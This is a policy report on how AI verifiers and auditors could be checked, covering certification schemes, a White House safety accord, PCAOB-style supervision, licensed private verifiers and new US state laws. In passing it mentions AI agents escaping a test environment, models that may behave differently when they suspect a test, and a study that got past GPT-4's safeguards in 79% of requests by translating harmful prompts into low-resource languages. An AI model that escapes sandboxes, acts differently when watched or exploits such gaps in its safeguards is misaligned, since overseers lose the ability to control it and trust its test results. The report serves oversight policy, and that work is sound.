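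Most of the schemes also give a careful developer little way to stand out. A company that barely meets ISO/IEC 42001 gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds it. Local Law 144 is the exception because it produces comparable figures, but employers with bad figures can often avoid publishing them.

A vendor could satisfy every scheme that applies to it and still leave all of these claims unproven:

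| Claim | Closest evidence from the schemes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The tool leaves a drug out of fewer than 1% of this hospital's letters | AIUC-1's tests, if the vendor treats the tool as an agent | Enough trials on letters like the hospital's |
| The underlying model behaves as well in use as it does in tests | AIUC-1's quarterly tests | A way to tell whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test |
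| The model's safeguards would stop a skilled criminal from causing a catastrophe | AIUC-1's control on catastrophic misuse | A requirement to attack the safeguards rather than document them |
| The model's developer has no more dangerous model in secret use | ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 audits of that developer | The right to search beyond the scope the developer agreed to |
| This vendor's system is safer than a competitor's | Local Law 144's ratios, for bias in hiring | A common measure of safety that every vendor has to publish |

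## Who checks the verifiers

Existing certificates reveal little about how frontier developers control their most powerful models. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia promised to let outsiders check those controls when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers:

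1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

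When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the company's monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team should find out how the agent escaped, and the outside auditor should check that the repair works. If managers delay the repair, the board committee should insist on it.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

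An auditor hired in December could therefore start work before the company has written the standards to audit against. The company writes those standards itself, so it could pass by writing weak ones. The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor. An accountancy firm that spent two weeks reading policy documents might count, and so might METR's team, which works inside Anthropic's offices. The December statement's passage on auditors, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not include the word "independent".

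The accord creates no new legal requirements, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that lied to customers about an audit might break consumer protection law, but one that hired a lenient auditor would still have kept its promise.

Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of assessors' work. An expert in attacking models may know little about company controls, and an accountant may know little about models, so neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai discloses that Schellman sells AI audits. Stricter rules would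 probably help an established firm like Schellman.

Another auditor is open about the commercial motive. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The problem Akerlof described among car sellers also arises among verifiers. If a developer needs only a report, and its customers cannot tell a thorough one from a shallow one, the cheaper verifier gets the work.

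### What is missing

Company accounts, medicine and aviation have institutions that keep the checkers honest and competent. AI has only fragments of them.

| Institution | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence requirements | Set out what people must know before they test or audit AI | ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of AI management; Britain has announced plans for a wider framework |
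| Accreditation for testing models | Confirm that a laboratory can test models competently | Accreditors assess certifiers of company management, but have few agreed methods for testing dangerous abilities |
| Inspection | Re-examine a sample of each verifier's work | AIUC accredits auditors for its own scheme; no public body appears to inspect verifiers across schemes |
| Complaints and sanctions | Investigate bad verifiers and remove them | California plans a public registry by 2029 |
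| Liability for negligent reports | Make careless verifiers compensate people who relied on them | General law applies, with little or no case law on AI |

The gaps make one another worse. Inspectors need an agreed standard for careful testing before they can call a test careless, and regulators cannot punish bad work that nobody has inspected.

Inspection also works better on verifiers that do many audits than on those that do few. Suppose a verifier saves $10,000 on each audit by skipping half the tests. An inspector re-examines one audit in 20 and notices the shortcut 80% of the time, so each bad audit has a 4% chance of discovery. A fine would have to exceed $250,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable. A verifier that cheats on 100 audits of products like the hospital's letter-summarising tool has a 98% chance of being caught, so the threat of losing its licence would be serious. One that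 cheats on three audits of frontier developers has only a 12% chance of being caught. Because there are so few of these audits, the inspector would need to examine every one.

Liability could make verifiers careful without an inspector, but whoever is harmed by a bad report is often not the verifier's client. If a vendor pays for an audit of its tool and a hospital relies on the report, the hospital has no contract with the verifier. In 1931 New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on those accounts. The court feared that accountants could otherwise owe unlimited sums to strangers. Many American courts now allow claims from a limited group that the accountant knew would rely on the report.

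A similar rule for AI would let the hospital sue if the verifier knew that hospitals would use its report. But a verifier that earns $30,000 from an audit and has a 3% chance of losing a $1 million claim would, on average, lose its whole fee, so it would raise its price or stop offering audits. No verifier could pay for a catastrophe, so a workable rule would probably cap liability at a sum that verifiers can insure but would still hate to lose.

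### Training a profession first

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with professionals because it judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of the other two, though it thought a regulated professional body would also be premature.

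Its reasons were practical. Certifying a procedure can suggest that experts agree on the best method when they do not, and can make the method harder to change. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Firms are hard to accredit because their services range from legal advice to technical testing, and few standards exist to assess them against.

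The government therefore planned a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that already work on standards and accreditation. In its first year, it would write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and list the information that verifiers need from their clients. Professional certification or registration would follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

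Britain's assurance firms had an estimated 12,500 employees but struggled to recruit people with the right mix of skills. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors need to judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS.

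Inspectors need the knowledge that this plan is meant to develop, so the work will be useful whatever institutions follow. But individual competence does little about pressure from clients. A well-trained auditor may find a serious fault and still work for a firm that wants the client to renew its contract next year. A voluntary code also has little effect on people who do not sign it. Doctors and lawyers take their codes seriously partly because a regulator can stop them from practising.

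Timing is another problem. Illinois has already required audits of the largest frontier developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents a column arguing that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Supporters of a gradual approach could take this as proof that training should have come first, but those who favor mandates could reply that few people will train for a profession until someone has to hire them.

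### A supervisor for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Until 2002, American accountancy firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls while Enron was collapsing and found that they gave reasonable assurance of good work. Congress then created the PCAOB, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

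A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed on an American stock exchange. The board's inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients every year and others at least once every three years. They choose audits, read the working papers and look for skipped steps or conclusions that the evidence does not support. The board also writes auditing standards and can fine or ban auditors.

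The prospect of inspection seems to change how auditors behave. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of these auditors could not be inspected because their governments did not let the board's inspectors in. Those who could be inspected were more likely than the rest to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

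An AI supervisor could read a verifier's records of which tests it ran, which requests the developer refused and how its draft findings changed before publication. It could also rerun some of the tests. This wouldn't change who pays the verifier, but it would make a lenient report riskier to write.

Inspectors can check much of an AI verifier's work, even though AI verifiers lack the detailed rules that accountants have about what a good audit involves. They can check whether the verifier ran the tests it described, reported the failures and disclosed its other business with the developer. They could hardly fault a verifier for choosing the wrong test for deception while experts disagree about whether any test for it works. Standards for these harder judgements could develop as inspectors see what different verifiers do.

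The supervisor can also be captured and come to serve the firms it supervises. People with the right expertise may move between the two, as they do in accountancy. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it improve the paperwork beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. The pool of experts is even smaller in AI. Waiting periods between jobs and unannounced inspections would make similar misconduct harder.

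A supervisor can also lose political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate removed the provision. An AI supervisor would also have to see developers' secrets, or at least the verifiers' notes about them, which would create another way for those secrets to leak.

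### A market of licensed verifiers

The most ambitious design gives private verifiers some of a regulator's work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Under their plan, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw a licence if results are poor.

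That plan requires companies to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer certified by an approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom's proposal for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) also has the government set outcomes and license private verifiers, with legal protection as a possible reward for the companies they verify. Such protection could make verification profitable even if customers would pay nothing extra for it.

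California's SB 813, as introduced in February 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems. Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models in civil cases. By January 2026 the bill had become a plan for a state AI standards and safety commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

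A California Assembly committee analysed a version of the bill in which the commission would write two sets of standards. Minimum standards would show whether a system met Californian law, and advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded the minimum. The advanced standards would have given careful developers a recognised way to stand out from rivals that merely comply, which most present certificates do not offer. The commission would also have had procedures for suspending auditors.

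The bill passed its final votes on 30 August by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The signed law's title, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer mentions a commission. Instead, the law directs a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for IVOs, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Neither that article nor StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions a duty on developers to hire an IVO or any protection from lawsuits, which suggests that the legislature dropped the protection.

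States passed four laws on the subject in 2026, including California's. Transparency Coalition, which summarises them, is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the California and Illinois bills.

| Law | What it does | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Starts work on standards for IVOs | The standards themselves |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits | The registry, due by 1 January 2029 |
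| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication | A supply of qualified auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how the state could license IVOs | A licensing bill, possibly in early 2027 |

Illinois has created demand for audits, and California has started to build a supply of approved auditors. California's AB 1405 is also the closest any of these states has come to a complaints system. It will let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, according to a bill summary by the news organisation CalMatters. But an auditor could complete several annual audits in Illinois before California's registry opens.

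On 18 November, Newsom published a plan for carrying out California's new AI laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the plan, saying it reflected many of Fathom's own recommendations. In July, members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom (2026) called the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification. But *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events, oversight under the bill would begin too late.

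### Objections to licensed verifiers

Developers would choose among licensed verifiers, and many would prefer the least demanding one. Competition meant to improve verification methods could therefore make verifiers more lenient. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge verifiers by their results and be able to withdraw their licences. That might work for common failures, which officials would soon notice.

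When disasters are rare, results arrive too late to judge verifiers by. Suppose a strict verifier oversees ten developers and keeps each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lenient verifier with ten clients allows 1 in 100. After five years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 60% chance. Both will probably have clean records, even though the lenient verifier has allowed ten times as much risk.

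The government would therefore have to judge how well verifiers look for danger, and choose carefully how to reward them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market as a game in which companies and private regulators copy the strategies that have earned the most. If the government pays the regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, the plan can fail, because companies learn to behave when regulators are looking hard. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

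Checking verifiers requires someone else to find what they missed. A government laboratory could retest some of the models they tested, as engineering colleges did with factory chimneys in Gujarat. It could also plant a fault in a model and see which verifiers find it.

Capture is a danger here too, and a shortage of verifiers makes it worse. If only three can examine frontier models, withdrawing the licence of one would leave its clients without a verifier and the other two with too much work, so the regulator would have little power over any of them. Accountancy has had this problem since Andersen's collapse left four firms large enough to audit most of the biggest companies. The threat to withdraw a licence would be more believable if public money helped new verifiers start up, or if a government examiner could step in temporarily.

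Critics of legal protection fear that companies will get it too easily. A certified developer that is protected from lawsuits has less reason to do more than the verifier requires. An injured person may also lose compensation because of a test they had no say in. The risk is greatest when the verifier is lenient, since the developer then saves money on both safety and damages.

Supporters can answer that nobody will join a voluntary scheme without some reward, and that the protection need not be complete. Instead of granting immunity, which ends the case, the law could presume that a verified company took reasonable care and let evidence overturn that presumption. A legislature could also limit the protection to harms that the verifier examined, and remove it if the developer misled the verifier or changed the model afterwards. A certificate for accurate summaries would then not protect a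 developer if a criminal used its model to design a weapon. Each limit also makes the certificate less valuable to the developer, so the legislature has to choose between high participation and strong protection for victims.

### Testing by the government itself

Private verification may seem unnecessary when governments can test models themselves. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the American government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including secret intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A private verifier testing whether a model could help to make a nerve agent may not be allowed to know the correct answer. A government laboratory also doesn't risk losing clients if it reports unfavourable results.

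The agreements that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, made with developers in May cover joint research and testing both before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the same article reports that CAISI's previous director had been pushed out after four days in the job. A testing centre that answers to politicians can change direction quickly, and developers may doubt that it will treat them equally.

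Secrecy also limits how far government tests can help careful developers win customers. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting models only with companies that might take part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the plan.

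There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, and governments are the natural choice to test for dangers that involve secret information. They are less suited to checking thousands of ordinary products, which would take far more staff than any AI institute has. A country could test the most dangerous abilities itself, leave the rest to private verifiers, and use its own laboratory to check their work.

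### Small developers and poorer countries

Every layer of supervision adds a cost that verifiers pass on to their clients. California officials estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could easily afford that, but a university group that does two audits a year would have to add $50,000 to the price of each or stop auditing.

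Small developers also have difficulty paying for the audits themselves. Desai accepts that a process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market, and wants requirements to match the risk. The Illinois law does this by applying only to major frontier developers. Small vendors could also share costs. If someone has already audited the language model that 500 of them use, each needs to pay only for checks on its own software and settings.

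Poorer countries may have few local verifiers, and their hospitals and banks will mostly buy systems developed elsewhere. Accepting foreign certificates saves them money, and accreditation bodies already have international agreements to recognise one another's work. But a foreign verifier may never have tested the product in the languages its new users speak. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu. By trying several such languages, they got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English.

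Developers have had three years to fix that weakness, but a buyer in South Africa would still want to see results in Zulu. Governments in a region could pay jointly for tests in their languages and require foreign vendors to take them. A small country has little power to insist on this alone, because a developer that earns almost nothing there can decline to sell.
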